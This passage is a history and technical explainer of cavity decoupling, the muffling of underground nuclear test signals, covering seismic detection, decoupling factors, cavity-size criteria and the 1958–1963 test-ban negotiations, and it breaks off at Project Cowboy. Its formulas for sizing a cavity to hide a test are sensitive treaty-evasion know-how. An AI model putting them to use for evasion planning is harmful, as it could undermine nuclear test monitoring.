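# Cavity decoupling and the politics of hypothetical nuclear test evasion

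## How underground explosions are detected and how a cavity muffles them

Testers can weaken the seismic waves from an underground nuclear explosion by setting off the device in a large cavity instead of packing it tightly in rock, a method called cavity decoupling. Air in the cavity takes up most of the energy, so the surrounding rock moves far less, and seismometers, which record ground motion, register what looks like a much smaller event. American scientists brought the idea into the negotiations on a nuclear test ban in 1959, and opponents of a complete ban have relied on it ever since. The evidence for it is thin. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical review by the research arm of the US national academies, lists three relevant nuclear explosions and describes the amount of muffling in one of them as uncertain.

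The question in 1959 was whether anyone could trust a state to keep a test ban if a hole in the ground could hide a test. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the outrage of the Soviet negotiators, who asked why a nation serious about an agreement would spend time and money on ways around it. (The CTBT is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions and is not in force.) Governments are still spending money on the problem. In September 2026 NNSA, the US agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, announced a chemical explosion under the Nevada desert meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (Singh, 2026) reported that the experiment was aimed at detecting decoupled explosions.

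Detecting underground tests depends heavily on seismology because a well-contained test leaves few other traces. Satellites can detect the flash of an explosion in the atmosphere, and underwater listening systems can pick up one in the ocean. The physicists Brown and Bethe, in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, pointed out that a fully contained explosion gives off no electromagnetic signal and releases no radioactivity into the air, so only the shaking of the ground can reveal it. An evader may not achieve full containment, because vaporised material can seep up through cracks in hard rock. Such a leak could expose a test that seismometers had missed, according to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), a seismological study of small events around that date.

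### Waves, noise and magnitude

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. One kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT, or about 4.2 trillion joules. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons.

An underground explosion turns only a small fraction of its yield into seismic waves. P-waves, which are pulses of compression like sound waves in air, travel fastest and reach a distant station first. S-waves, which shake the rock from side to side, come later, and surface waves, which travel along the ground, come last. Beyond about 2,000 kilometres, seismologists work mostly with waves that have travelled deep through the Earth's interior. Closer in, they can use regional waves, which stay in the crust or just beneath it, arrive stronger and keep more of their high frequencies.

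The Office of Technology Assessment, then an advisory body of the US Congress, wrote in 1988 that a seismometer could register a movement of a hundred-millionth of a centimetre, about the spacing between atoms. But wind, ocean waves and rush-hour traffic keep the ground in constant motion, and a signal is useful only if it stands out from this background noise. Analysts can reduce the noise by using an array, a cluster of seismometers a few kilometres across. They shift the recordings in time so that a wave from a chosen direction lines up on all of them, then add the recordings together, which strengthens the signal and cancels much of the noise.

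In July 1985, an array of this kind in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton Soviet test 3,800 kilometres away. The signal was about 30 times as strong as the noise, so the array could have detected much smaller explosions. But if a cavity had weakened the waves by a factor of 70, the figure cited most often in this debate, the signal would have been less than half as strong as the noise, and the array would probably have missed it.

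Seismologists state the size of an event as a magnitude. For P-waves the formula is

m = log₁₀(A/T) + B

where A is the largest vertical movement of the ground in the first few seconds of the P-wave, T is the period of the wave, and B is a correction for the distance and depth of the event. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit of magnitude is a tenfold change in wave amplitude. The Office of Technology Assessment equated magnitude 4.0 with a coupled explosion of about one kiloton in hard rock, a coupled explosion being one in close contact with the rock around it.

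That equivalence is loose. Depending on the rock and on how the testers place the device, the same magnitude can correspond to yields that differ by a factor of ten. Richards and Zavales quote two relations that seismologists fitted to real tests, with Y as the yield in kilotons:

- Nevada, in wet tuff (a rock made of volcanic ash): m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y
- the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

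A seismic magnitude of 4.75 meant an explosion of roughly 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan, because Kazakhstan's old, stable crust weakens seismic waves less than Nevada's young, active crust does.

### Detection and identification

Detecting an event means noticing that it occurred and, in practice, locating it. Its latitude, longitude, depth and time are four unknowns, so analysts usually want P-wave arrival times from at least four stations. They also have to work out which signals on different records came from the same event, and early attempts at this went badly. The first underground nuclear explosion to contain all its radioactive products was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada in September 1957. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that its signals had carried no further than 400 kilometres. After knowledgeable scientists protested, the commission raised the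 figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a record from Alaska. But Richards and Zavales note that this record contains numerous signals of about the same size within a single day, so it is hard to say that the one attributed to Rainier came from Nevada.

Identification means telling an explosion from an earthquake. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, more than 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep for a nuclear test or in an implausible location. Seismologists identify the rest from their seismic waves. An explosion pushes outward evenly and produces mainly P-waves, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of crust slip past each other and produce mainly S-waves. The two also differ in the strength of their surface waves relative to their P-waves, and in their mix of high and low frequencies. No single method is completely reliable, and all of them require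 a clearer signal than detection does. The usual rule of thumb put the threshold for confident identification about half a magnitude unit above the detection threshold.

Small events are also far more numerous than large ones. The world has about 7,500 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that anyone monitoring the Soviet Union would have faced perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 chemical explosions a year around magnitude 2, on top of the earthquakes. A chemical explosion pushes outward just as a nuclear one does. A cheat might therefore succeed by reducing a magnitude-4 event to magnitude 2, even if several stations record it, provided nobody can distinguish it from quarry blasts.

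### What the rock does

A coupled explosion releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second. A bubble of vaporised rock and bomb material forms, at about a million degrees and several million atmospheres of pressure, and drives a shock wave into the surrounding rock. Near the centre, the shock vaporises, melts and crushes the rock. It weakens as it spreads, until it can no longer break the rock. Beyond that point, the rock compresses, springs back and, after a few oscillations, returns to its original state. This behaviour is called elastic, and the stress beyond which the rock fails to recover is its elastic limit. The oscillations in this elastic zone travel outward as seismic waves.

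At low frequencies, the amplitude of the seismic waves from an underground explosion is roughly proportional to the volume of new cavity the explosion creates. A coupled explosion starts in a hole of negligible size and ends in a large one, and the rock it displaces pushes outward on the rock beyond.

In a large cavity, the same energy mostly heats the air. In the National Research Council's example of a one-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity about 25 metres in radius, the gas pressure rises by as much as 100 atmospheres, compared with millions of atmospheres in a coupled explosion. The pressure in the cavity is spread over a very large wall, which bulges slightly and then springs back.

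A rough calculation shows how little the cavity expands. In elasticity theory, a pressure P inside a spherical cavity of radius r pushes the wall outward by Pr/4μ, where μ is the rock's stiffness against shear, about 14 gigapascals for salt. At 100 atmospheres and a radius of 25 metres, the wall moves by less than half a centimetre, and the cavity gains about 35 cubic metres. By contrast, Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton coupled explosion that the United States set off in a salt dome in Mississippi, left a cavity 16.7 metres in radius, or some 3,700 cubic metres per kiloton. That is about 100 times as much. The calculation leaves out a great deal, but its result is in the same range as the factor of about 70 that American scientists measured in 1966, when they set off a smaller nuclear device inside the Salmon cavity.

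### The decoupling factor

The decoupling factor is the ratio of the seismic amplitude an explosion produces when packed tightly in rock, or "coupled", to the amplitude it produces in a cavity. A decoupling factor of D lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ D, so a factor of 10 lowers it by 1.0, a factor of 70 by 1.85, and a factor of 300 by about 2.5. With these factors, a one-kiloton explosion that would register magnitude 4.0 when coupled would register 3.0, 2.15 or about 1.5.

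The factor of 300 is a 1959 estimate by Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US government. It combines the effect of the cavity with a difference between two kinds of rock. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* shows how such a number arises by comparing a calculated signal for 1.7 kilotons in a salt cavity with the measured signal from Rainier, which went off in tuff. Chemical explosions in salt later made it possible to compare salt with salt and so isolate the effect of the cavity. From that comparison, Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, reported a factor of about 120. He attributed the remaining factor of two or three to the rock, since a coupled explosion gives a weaker signal in salt than in tuff.

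The muffling also varies with frequency, so a single number can't fully describe it. Factors such as 70 apply at low frequencies, and the muffling is weaker at high frequencies.

### How large a cavity has to be

Seismologists call an explosion fully decoupled when the cavity is large enough that the surrounding rock stays within its elastic limit. The usual test for this is the Latter criterion, which sets a ceiling on the pressure at the cavity wall:

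P ≤ 0.5 × ρ × g × h

Here ρ is the average density of the rock, g the acceleration of gravity and h the depth. The product ρgh is the overburden pressure, the weight of the overlying rock on each square metre. Most rock withstands compression much better than tension. Deep underground, the overburden compresses the rock, but pressure inside a cavity counteracts that compression. If the cavity pressure rises too far, the wall goes into tension and begins to crack or flow. Holding the pressure to half the overburden leaves a margin for the blast's brief initial shock, which strains the wall more than the steady gas pressure that follows.

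For salt at a depth of 900 metres, with a density of about 2,200 kilograms per cubic metre, the sum is

0.5 × 2,200 × 9.8 × 900 ≈ 9.7 million pascals

or about 10 megapascals, close to 100 atmospheres.

The pressure of a gas depends on its energy per unit of volume, so the pressure in the cavity is proportional to the yield divided by the cavity's volume. Keeping the pressure within a fixed limit therefore requires a volume proportional to the yield. Because the volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, the radius grows only as the cube root of the yield. Ten times the yield requires ten times the volume but only 2.15 times the radius.

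In *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions*, Latter, Martinelli and colleagues (1960) used what they called the Geneva specification, a cavity volume of 70 cubic metres per ton of yield. A one-kiloton explosion would therefore need 70,000 cubic metres, a sphere with a radius of nearly 26 metres. The Office of Technology Assessment used a radius of 25 metres for one kiloton in salt and, by the cube-root rule, 43 metres for five kilotons.

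Later estimates of the cavity size needed for full decoupling differ slightly. For five kilotons in salt, the National Research Council gives a diameter of 73 metres and the Office of Technology Assessment gives 86. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* assumes a radius of about 20 metres for one kiloton. A few metres matter because a sphere with a radius of 25 metres has almost twice the volume of one with a radius of 20 metres. No measurement shows which estimate is right, because the only nuclear explosion known to have come close to full decoupling had a yield of 0.38 kilotons.

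### Cavities that are larger or smaller than that

Once a cavity is large enough for its wall to respond elastically, enlarging it further does not reduce the low-frequency signal. The volume added by the elastic bulge is the wall's area times its movement, 4πr² × Pr/4μ, or πPr³/μ. The yield fixes Pr³, because pressure is inversely proportional to the cavity's volume. Doubling the radius cuts the pressure to an eighth, but the wall then has four times the area and moves a quarter as far, so the added volume is unchanged. A fully decoupled explosion therefore still sends out seismic waves, and their low-frequency strength depends on the yield and the stiffness of the rock.

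If the cavity is too small, the pressure drives the wall past its elastic limit and the explosion is only partially decoupled, with weaker muffling. How much weaker is disputed. Before the chemical tests, some had expected decoupling to work completely or not at all. Latter found that a charge whose pressure exceeded the elastic condition about fifteenfold still had a decoupling factor of about 30, down from about 120. He concluded that a violator would not need a generous safety margin, and that a cavity fit for one or two kilotons might hide twenty. The National Research Council concludes from later evidence that in salt the decoupling factor falls steeply as the wall pressure rises from one to two times the overburden pressure. The council's reading deserves more weight because it had data from a nuclear explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity too small to decouple it fully, while Latter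 was extrapolating from charges of at most 2,000 pounds of conventional explosive. Still, one explosion is limited evidence for how the decoupling factor varies with pressure.

### Weaker waves and apparent yield

Writers on the subject often assume that a signal 70 times weaker makes the explosion look 70 times smaller. The National Research Council does so when it compares a fully decoupled 10-kiloton explosion to a coupled one of 150 tons. *Sensitivity of seismically cued antineutrino detectors to nuclear explosions* (2017), which considers a different way of measuring yield, also applies the factor of 70 to the apparent yield.

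The two statements match only if amplitude grows in proportion to yield, which means a slope b of exactly 1 in a relation of the form m = a + b log₁₀ Y. In general, a decoupling factor D divides the apparent yield by D raised to the power 1/b. The slopes for Nevada and Kazakhstan are both below 1, so decoupling reduces the apparent yield by much more than a factor of D.

| Decoupling factor | Drop in magnitude | 1 kiloton looks like (slope 1) | 1 kiloton looks like (Nevada slope, 0.81) | 1 kiloton looks like (Kazakhstan slope, 0.75) |
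|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 100 tons | 58 tons | 46 tons |
| 70 | 1.85 | 14 tons | 5 tons | 3.5 tons |
| 300 | 2.5 | 3 tons | 0.9 tons | 0.5 tons |

The proportional rule is probably the better guide for small explosions, because new cavity volume grows roughly in proportion to yield, and low-frequency amplitude grows with that volume. The fitted slopes come largely from bigger tests, whose spectra begin to fall off near the frequencies used to measure P-wave magnitude, around one cycle per second. This reduces the measured amplitude of big tests but not of small ones. A yield of a few tons is also well below the range that the Nevada and Kazakhstan lines describe.

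Conversions between yield and magnitude are unreliable for explosions this small, as a recent test shows. *Seismic DAS observations of a large underground chemical explosion in dry tuff* (2025) gives a magnitude of 1.7 for an October 2023 blast in Nevada equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT. Instruments at least 250 kilometres away recorded it, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions*. The Nevada relation for wet tuff predicts a magnitude of about 2.5, and a relation with a slope of 1 from the same starting point predicts about 2.1. Part of the gap is probably because dry, porous rock absorbs more of the energy, and the magnitude scales may also differ.

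The choice of slope also changes the magnitude that monitors should expect from a hidden test, but in the opposite direction. The National Research Council puts fully decoupled explosions of 1 and 10 kilotons at Azgir, a former Soviet site in the salt of western Kazakhstan, at magnitudes 2.4 and 3.4. These estimates are scaled down from a 64-kiloton coupled explosion of magnitude 6.06 at the same site, again using the proportional rule, under which a tenfold increase in yield adds one full unit of magnitude. With a slope of 0.75, the one-kiloton test would come out near 2.9, and that half-unit difference is about the gap between the magnitude needed to detect an event and the magnitude needed to identify it.

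## How the cavity theory entered the test-ban talks, 1958 to 1963

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. Fallout from atmospheric tests had made testing unpopular around the world. President Eisenhower called the announcement a gimmick, but he responded by proposing that scientists first work out how to monitor a ban. The scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, at what became known as the Conference of Experts.

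Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, describe an American delegation of scientists who had almost no instructions. Their history draws on the verbatim records and interviews with many participants. Washington never told the delegates how large an undetected explosion the United States could tolerate, although the design of a monitoring network depended on this. The Soviet Union sent a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, along with its scientists.

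### The Conference of Experts

Most of the argument was about the number of monitoring stations. The Western scientists trusted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake, which was the direction the ground first moves when the P-wave arrives. An explosion first moves the ground upward at every station, while an earthquake first moves it downward at some. Analysts needed a clear signal from at least five stations to use this test.

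The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Harold Brown of the Livermore weapons laboratory and Richard Latter of RAND, Albert Latter's brother, calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650. Sir William Penney, who led the British scientists, then proposed a network designed around five kilotons instead of one, which needed only 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Both sides agreed to recommend it. The experts expected this "Geneva system" to recognise about 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent in strength to a five-kiloton explosion. That would leave 20 to 100 suspicious events a year worldwide, whose sites inspectors might have to visit.

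The seismic estimates were based on a single contained underground nuclear explosion, Rainier, which was also the only evidence of what inspectors might find. Investigators who knew exactly where Rainier had gone off still needed more than two months to reach any radioactive material.

Herbert Scoville, an adviser to the American delegation, nevertheless came away confident. With inspections, he wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a violator "could not feel secure against exposure no matter what precautions he took". The delegates had given some thought to cheating. The Western side refused to rely on existing Soviet seismic stations because an operator could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires. Brown described several ways to make an explosion harder to identify. Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist and a prominent supporter of a test ban, presented a paper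 concluding that decoupling would not work.

Edward Teller, the physicist who became the best-known opponent of a ban, complained that the conference had ignored deliberate evasion. "In the contest between the bootlegger and the police," he wrote, "the bootlegger has a great advantage" (quoted in Richards and Zavales). The conference had not ignored evasion entirely, but Jacobson and Stein found that the experts' report mentioned concealment only in passing, and the one paper on cavities had reached the wrong answer. Teller had already published the bootlegging comparison in January 1958, six months before the conference opened and about a year before anyone showed him a cavity that would work, so he had not formed his opinion by studying the Geneva system.

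### The Hardtack data

Formal treaty negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, with all three nuclear powers due to suspend testing. In the weeks before the deadline, the United States set off eight underground explosions in Nevada as part of the Hardtack II series. Two of them, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), produced good seismic records. On 5 January 1959, the American delegation told the Soviet side that these records had undermined the experts' conclusions.

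Seismologists had originally put Rainier at magnitude 4.25, using seven stations near the test. For Logan and Blanca they had seventeen, and comparing the readings showed that the original seven tended to read high. The first calculation had also left out three stations at similar distances that had not recorded Rainier. The revised magnitude was 4.06. Even this small correction meant that many more earthquakes had the same magnitude as an explosion of a given yield. The records also suggested that the first movement of the ground had to be three times as strong as the background noise, rather than twice, before an analyst could trust its direction. According to the Americans, the Geneva system would now identify 90 per cent of events only from about 20 kilotons upward, instead of from five.

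On 28 January, Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, gave a Senate subcommittee the most alarming estimate, that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales report that he placed 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China, while Jacobson and Stein give the upper figure as 600. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the true number in those two countries was about zero.

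Romney's error had several parts, and they all pushed the estimate upward. He assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, against a modern count of about 7,500. He thought a network as dense as Penney's would detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, while Richards and Zavales put the limit at 3 to 3.5 even for a sparser network. He also underestimated how strongly a Soviet test would shake the ground. The formula he apparently used was

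m = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

which gives magnitude 4.4 for five kilotons. The relation that seismologists later fitted to tests in Kazakhstan gives 5.0. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so a difference of 0.6 cuts their number to about a quarter. Combined with the lower worldwide count, this means that Romney overestimated the number of earthquakes as large as a five-kiloton test in Kazakhstan by a factor of about ten, before any allowance for better detection and identification.

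People at the time had reason to be cautious about the Hardtack results. The scientists who first briefed the American and British ambassadors on them thought the change was within experimental error. The correction to Rainier's magnitude was 0.19, and the measurement was uncertain by 0.4 either way. Two Soviet scientists made the same objection in *Pravda* that January, and on this point they were right. By April 1960 the correction had dominated the negotiations for more than a year. That month Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who had helped to present the American case, told Congress that good counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. Extending those counts to the Soviet Union introduced more uncertainty than the whole Hardtack correction. He said the correction's importance had probably "been overemphasized in the United States".

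### Latter's 300 and the Berkner Panel's ten

After the Conference of Experts, Teller asked scientists at Livermore and RAND to look for ways to defeat the Geneva system. He wanted results by January 1959, when Eisenhower's science advisers were due to visit Livermore. The scientists considered setting off a bomb in a mountain, in a porous container like an eggshell, and in a container that would expand like a lung. None of these schemes looked practical.

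Shortly before the visit, Albert Latter returned to the problem Bethe had worked on in Geneva. According to Jacobson and Stein, he decided that Bethe's calculations, while not exactly mistaken, did not apply to a cavity large enough for the rock around it to stay elastic. Latter had only a rough figure, a reduction of several hundred times, but Teller dropped the other schemes and had him present this one. The advisers, including Bethe, accepted it in general terms almost at once.

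By March 1959 Latter had settled on a decoupling factor of 300, and a year later he still called it his best estimate. The figure of 70 dates from 1966, so nobody in these negotiations could have used it.

Killian, Eisenhower's special assistant for science, had already set up a panel under Lloyd Berkner, the head of a research consortium, to look for ways to improve the Geneva system. In late February he and James Fisk, who had led the American delegation at the Conference of Experts, extended its task to include the concealment of tests. Latter gave the panel his figure of a 300-fold reduction in the signal, and Bethe's own estimate was 700. But in the findings it sent to Eisenhower on 16 March, the panel stated only that decoupling could reduce the signal "by a factor of ten or more".

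Jacobson and Stein call this wording "grossly misleading", and they have a point, since the panel had heard no estimate close to ten. But the panel had theory and no measurements, and it asked for experiments to settle the matter. Its wording also set a minimum, so Richards and Zavales make the disagreement look sharper than it was when they present that minimum as a less pessimistic estimate than Latter's. Many scientists accepted the physics but doubted the engineering. To muffle a ten-kiloton explosion by a factor of 300, a violator would need a spherical hole 360 feet (110 metres) across and 3,000 feet underground.

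The Berkner Panel said much more about earthquakes. It calculated how many a year, worldwide, the Geneva system would fail to tell from an explosion:

| | As strong as 5 kilotons or more | As strong as 10 kilotons or more | As strong as 20 kilotons or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | 20–100 | not given | not given |
| Same network, using Hardtack data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Same network with better equipment and methods | 300 | 40 | 15 |

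The improvements in the last row were possible with existing technology. The main ones were 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten and the use of signs besides first motion. Money and equipment could therefore make up for much of the drop in estimated capability that resulted from the Hardtack data, but the panel had no comparable remedy for cavities.

The public knew nothing of this second problem. RAND circulated Latter's paper inside the government on 30 March, but the government did not release it until 22 December, partly for fear of teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. For most of 1959, officials and scientists who worried chiefly about cavities had to base their public arguments on the Hardtack data, so supporters of a ban had little chance to answer the cavity argument.

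### Eisenhower's offer of April 1959

On 13 April 1959 Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offering a choice. The two sides could keep working towards a ban on all tests if the Soviet Union gave way on three points: its demand for a veto in the body that would run the monitoring system, the procedure for on-site inspections, and early talks on detecting high-altitude tests. Otherwise they could start by banning tests in the atmosphere, up to a height of 50 kilometres, and leave underground and space tests for later. Khrushchev rejected the partial ban, saying that it would let the Americans go on testing underground and in space, and that monitors could police every kind of test anyway.

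Eisenhower had known of the cavity problem for weeks, but none of his conditions for a complete ban dealt with it. In November 1958, before Latter had done his calculation, Senator Albert Gore had proposed giving up on a complete ban, so the partial ban was not a response to Latter's theory.

In Moscow that February, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had suggested another solution, a fixed number of inspections a year. The idea had come from Yevgeny Fedorov, the chief Soviet scientist at the talks, who had told a British negotiator privately that the Soviet government would find it hard to accept an unlimited number. The size of the quota became one of the main points of dispute.

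### Technical Working Group II

For most of 1959, the Soviet delegation refused to discuss the Hardtack data. It agreed in November, and scientists from the three powers met in Geneva from 25 November to 18 December as Technical Working Group II. By then, most of the Western scientists considered decoupling a much more serious problem than the Hardtack results and saw no effective solution to it.

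Latter and Bethe presented the theory in the second week. Bethe was an obvious choice. He had told the 1958 conference that decoupling would fail, and he now had to admit that his calculations had been "not correct". He also wanted a test ban, so the Soviet scientists could not easily dismiss him as looking for reasons to avoid one. They could dismiss Latter that way, because he had written a book with Teller arguing that the Russians might well test in secret. Bethe later called the job a "doubtful honor" and wrote that he had felt "deeply embarrassed", because the theory implied that the Russians might cheat on an enormous scale.

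Bethe's position was still consistent. He thought Latter's physics was right, and his own estimate of the muffling was more than twice Latter's. He disagreed with Teller on separate questions: whether a state could dig the hole, whether it would take the risk, and whether a ban was worth having even though a state might cheat.

Bethe recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". Fedorov first questioned whether the agenda allowed the subject. After the presentation, he remarked that Latter's contribution was much like his previous one, the book with Teller. The Soviet scientists then tried to refute the theory with their own calculations. After several formal and informal meetings, they conceded that it was valid but maintained that nobody had shown it would work in practice.

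That was a fair statement of the evidence. The British reported a few small TNT explosions in cavities, which tended to support Latter's theory. Project Cowboy, an American series of chemical explosions in salt, fired its first shot on 17 December, the day before the meeting ended. The group never discussed that shot or whether anyone could build a large enough cavity. The Americans had brought in a specialist from an oil company study of underground storage, but he spent his week in Geneva helping Latter and others behind the scenes.

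The meeting failed over the Hardtack data and inspections. Seismic waves are weak at distances of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, because a layer in the Earth's upper mantle spreads them out. The Americans included readings from this "shadow zone" in the average magnitudes of Logan and Blanca, and the Soviet scientists wanted to leave them out. Including them lowered the averages, which raised the number of earthquakes of comparable magnitude.

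The two sides also discovered that the English and Russian texts of the 1958 report could be read as specifying different seismographs. The Americans built an instrument that matched the Soviet reading and ran it in Oklahoma beside one of the type they had used for Hardtack. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the Hardtack type recorded the first motion much more clearly, but the Soviet scientists still refused to accept the Hardtack records.

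The two sides also disagreed on the rules for choosing which events to inspect. According to the American scientists, the Soviet rules would have classed Logan and Blanca as earthquakes. Fedorov replied that the American rules would leave most recorded events under suspicion. The group's report consisted of a short account of its proceedings, an agreed list of technical improvements and three separate national statements. The two sides had come closer to agreement on decoupling than on almost any other important issue. In January 1960 Khrushchev himself told the Supreme Soviet that a state might be able to camouflage some underground explosions, but that any government that broke its word would cover itself with shame.

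### The threshold of magnitude 4.75

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a phased treaty. It would immediately ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and, as far as monitors could reach, in space. It would ban underground tests only if they produced a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more, a limit that the signatories would lower as research improved detection. Inspectors would visit the sites of 20 or 30 per cent of suspicious events, depending on the rules for choosing them. The Americans expected this to mean about twenty visits a year in the Soviet Union.

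American officials took magnitude 4.75 to mean about 19 or 20 kilotons, the yield they now thought the Geneva system could identify if the explosion was coupled. They made no allowance for cavities, and could hardly have done so, because the proposal limited the strength of the signal, not the yield. By Romney's formula, a coupled explosion of 100 kilotons would register about magnitude 5.2. A decoupling factor of 300 would reduce that to about 2.8, making the test legal as well as hard to detect.

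A month later Latter wrote that unnamed construction engineers considered cavities for 100-kiloton explosions feasible. His rule for full decoupling would require a spherical cavity nearly 240 metres across for an explosion of that size. He added that smaller cavities, which he thought could partly muffle a 20-kiloton explosion, already existed.

On 19 March Tsarapkin accepted the threshold but asked that all parties also promise not to test below it while their scientists carried out joint research. The Americans would have to rely on that promise for the tests that no one could monitor, including decoupled ones. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to refuse. James Douglas, the deputy secretary of defense, argued that having international inspectors inside the Soviet Union was worth more than anything the United States could gain from further testing. Eisenhower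 sided with Douglas, and on 29 March he and Macmillan agreed to a voluntary moratorium, provided it had a time limit.

Decoupling may have harmed the negotiations most in the dispute over how long the moratorium should last. The Soviet Union wanted four or five years, with no automatic right to resume testing at the end. Western governments wanted a shorter period and freedom to decide for themselves once it was over. Jacobson and Stein suggest a reason for the Soviet position. If research could never overcome a problem like decoupling, the Americans could let the moratorium run out, announce that small tests were still impossible to monitor, and start testing again. This is the historians' inference, but Tsarapkin said openly that he feared one party might obstruct the research and then use its failure as an excuse.

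### The hearings of April 1960

Two subcommittees of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held four days of public hearings that April, and Teller and Bethe both testified. They agreed the Geneva system could identify coupled explosions of about 19 kilotons or more. Teller thought decoupling was a grave weakness with no likely remedy. Bethe doubted anyone could decouple explosions of tens of kilotons in practice, and believed better monitoring could deal with the problem.

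TIME reported that the scientists had "unanimously made it plain" that the concealment of small explosions was outstripping their detection. This was roughly accurate about the science in 1960, but it left out the disagreement over how to respond.

The testimony also showed that distinguishing earthquakes from explosions would require far fewer control posts than detecting explosions decoupled in cavities. Richard Latter had calculated how many earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 would remain unidentified in the Soviet Union each year if only the three nuclear powers had control posts. The number was 53 with 21 posts on Soviet territory and 20 with 25 posts. Inspecting 30 per cent of those 20 would take only six visits. Bethe estimated that detecting a decoupled explosion even as large as 20 kilotons would require about 600 posts in the Soviet Union, as well as better instruments.

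Several members of Congress also concluded from the hearings that an inspection team would have almost no chance of finding proof of a violation. A survey by the Stanford Research Institute during Hardtack II had supported this conclusion. The American scientists had told their Soviet counterparts about the survey in Geneva in December but had chosen not to stress it.

### The treaty of 1963

For a few weeks in the spring of 1960 an agreement looked close. On 11 May scientists from the three countries met in Geneva to plan the joint research, and the Americans described a programme that included explosions to test Latter's theory. Mikhail Sadovsky, who led the Soviet group, said that his country would carry out no decoupling experiments. He gave political reasons and sounded almost apologetic. By then the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and on 16 May Khrushchev refused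 to continue a summit meeting in Paris unless Eisenhower condemned the flights. The United States postponed the nuclear explosions in its research programme because the two sides could not agree on safeguards against using them to develop weapons.

The negotiations continued under President Kennedy. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the Geneva conference adjourned for good in January 1962. That August the United States offered a choice of two treaties, one banning all tests and one banning all but underground tests. The three powers initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 25 July 1963. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but it left underground tests legal.

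Richards and Zavales attribute the omission of underground tests from the 1963 treaty largely to a general belief that seismologists could not monitor them well enough. Decoupling contributed to that belief, but the record of the talks suggests it was not the main obstacle between the governments. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department had opposed a separate test ban in August 1958, before Latter's theory existed. Eisenhower and Kennedy both kept seeking a complete ban after they learned of the theory. The American negotiators who went to Moscow in July 1963 still had instructions to try for one first, even though the question of hidden cavities was as unresolved as it had been in 1959.

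The dispute over the number of inspections had little to do with cavities either. Inspectors would visit sites where the network had recorded something suspicious, so they would have no site to visit if the network missed a muffled explosion. The United States based its demand for about twenty inspections a year on estimates of unidentified earthquakes, which the Hardtack data had inflated. Soviet delegates had mentioned two or three in private. If Romney and his colleagues had known how few earthquakes in the Soviet Union would be mistaken for a five-kiloton test, much of the technical case for the larger number would have disappeared, though the Soviet fear of espionage would have remained.

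The theory probably had more influence in Washington. A treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the Joint Committee's hearings kept public attention on the difficulty of policing underground tests. Jacobson and Stein doubt that the Senate would have approved the complete ban that the United States proposed in 1962 and 1963, even if the Soviet Union had accepted it. A senator who already distrusted the Soviet Union could dismiss any improvement in the monitoring network by citing the cavity theory. It is impossible to say how many votes that argument would have changed, because the Senate never considered such a treaty.

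The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Seismic records of these tests gave seismologists the data they had lacked in 1958, and by the late 1960s they could monitor underground explosions as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. But almost all of the tests were coupled, because a government that can legally test underground has little reason to dig a cavity first.

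## What explosions in cavities showed, 1959 to 1985

Most of the published measurements of cavity decoupling come from about twenty chemical charges and three nuclear explosions. Experimenters can get the decoupling factor directly by comparing seismograms from a cavity explosion and a coupled explosion of the same yield in the same rock. If the yields differ, they first have to scale one of the signals, and much of the disagreement about the results comes from that step.

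### Project Cowboy

The United States first tested Albert Latter's theory with conventional explosives, in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana. Project Cowboy used two spherical cavities about 800 feet (240 metres) underground, 12 and 30 feet across (3.7 and 9.1 metres). The experimenters set off eight charges inside the spheres and nine "coupled" charges packed tightly in the salt, ranging from 20 pounds to about a ton. They compared cavity and coupled shots of equal size, so they did not need to scale between yields.

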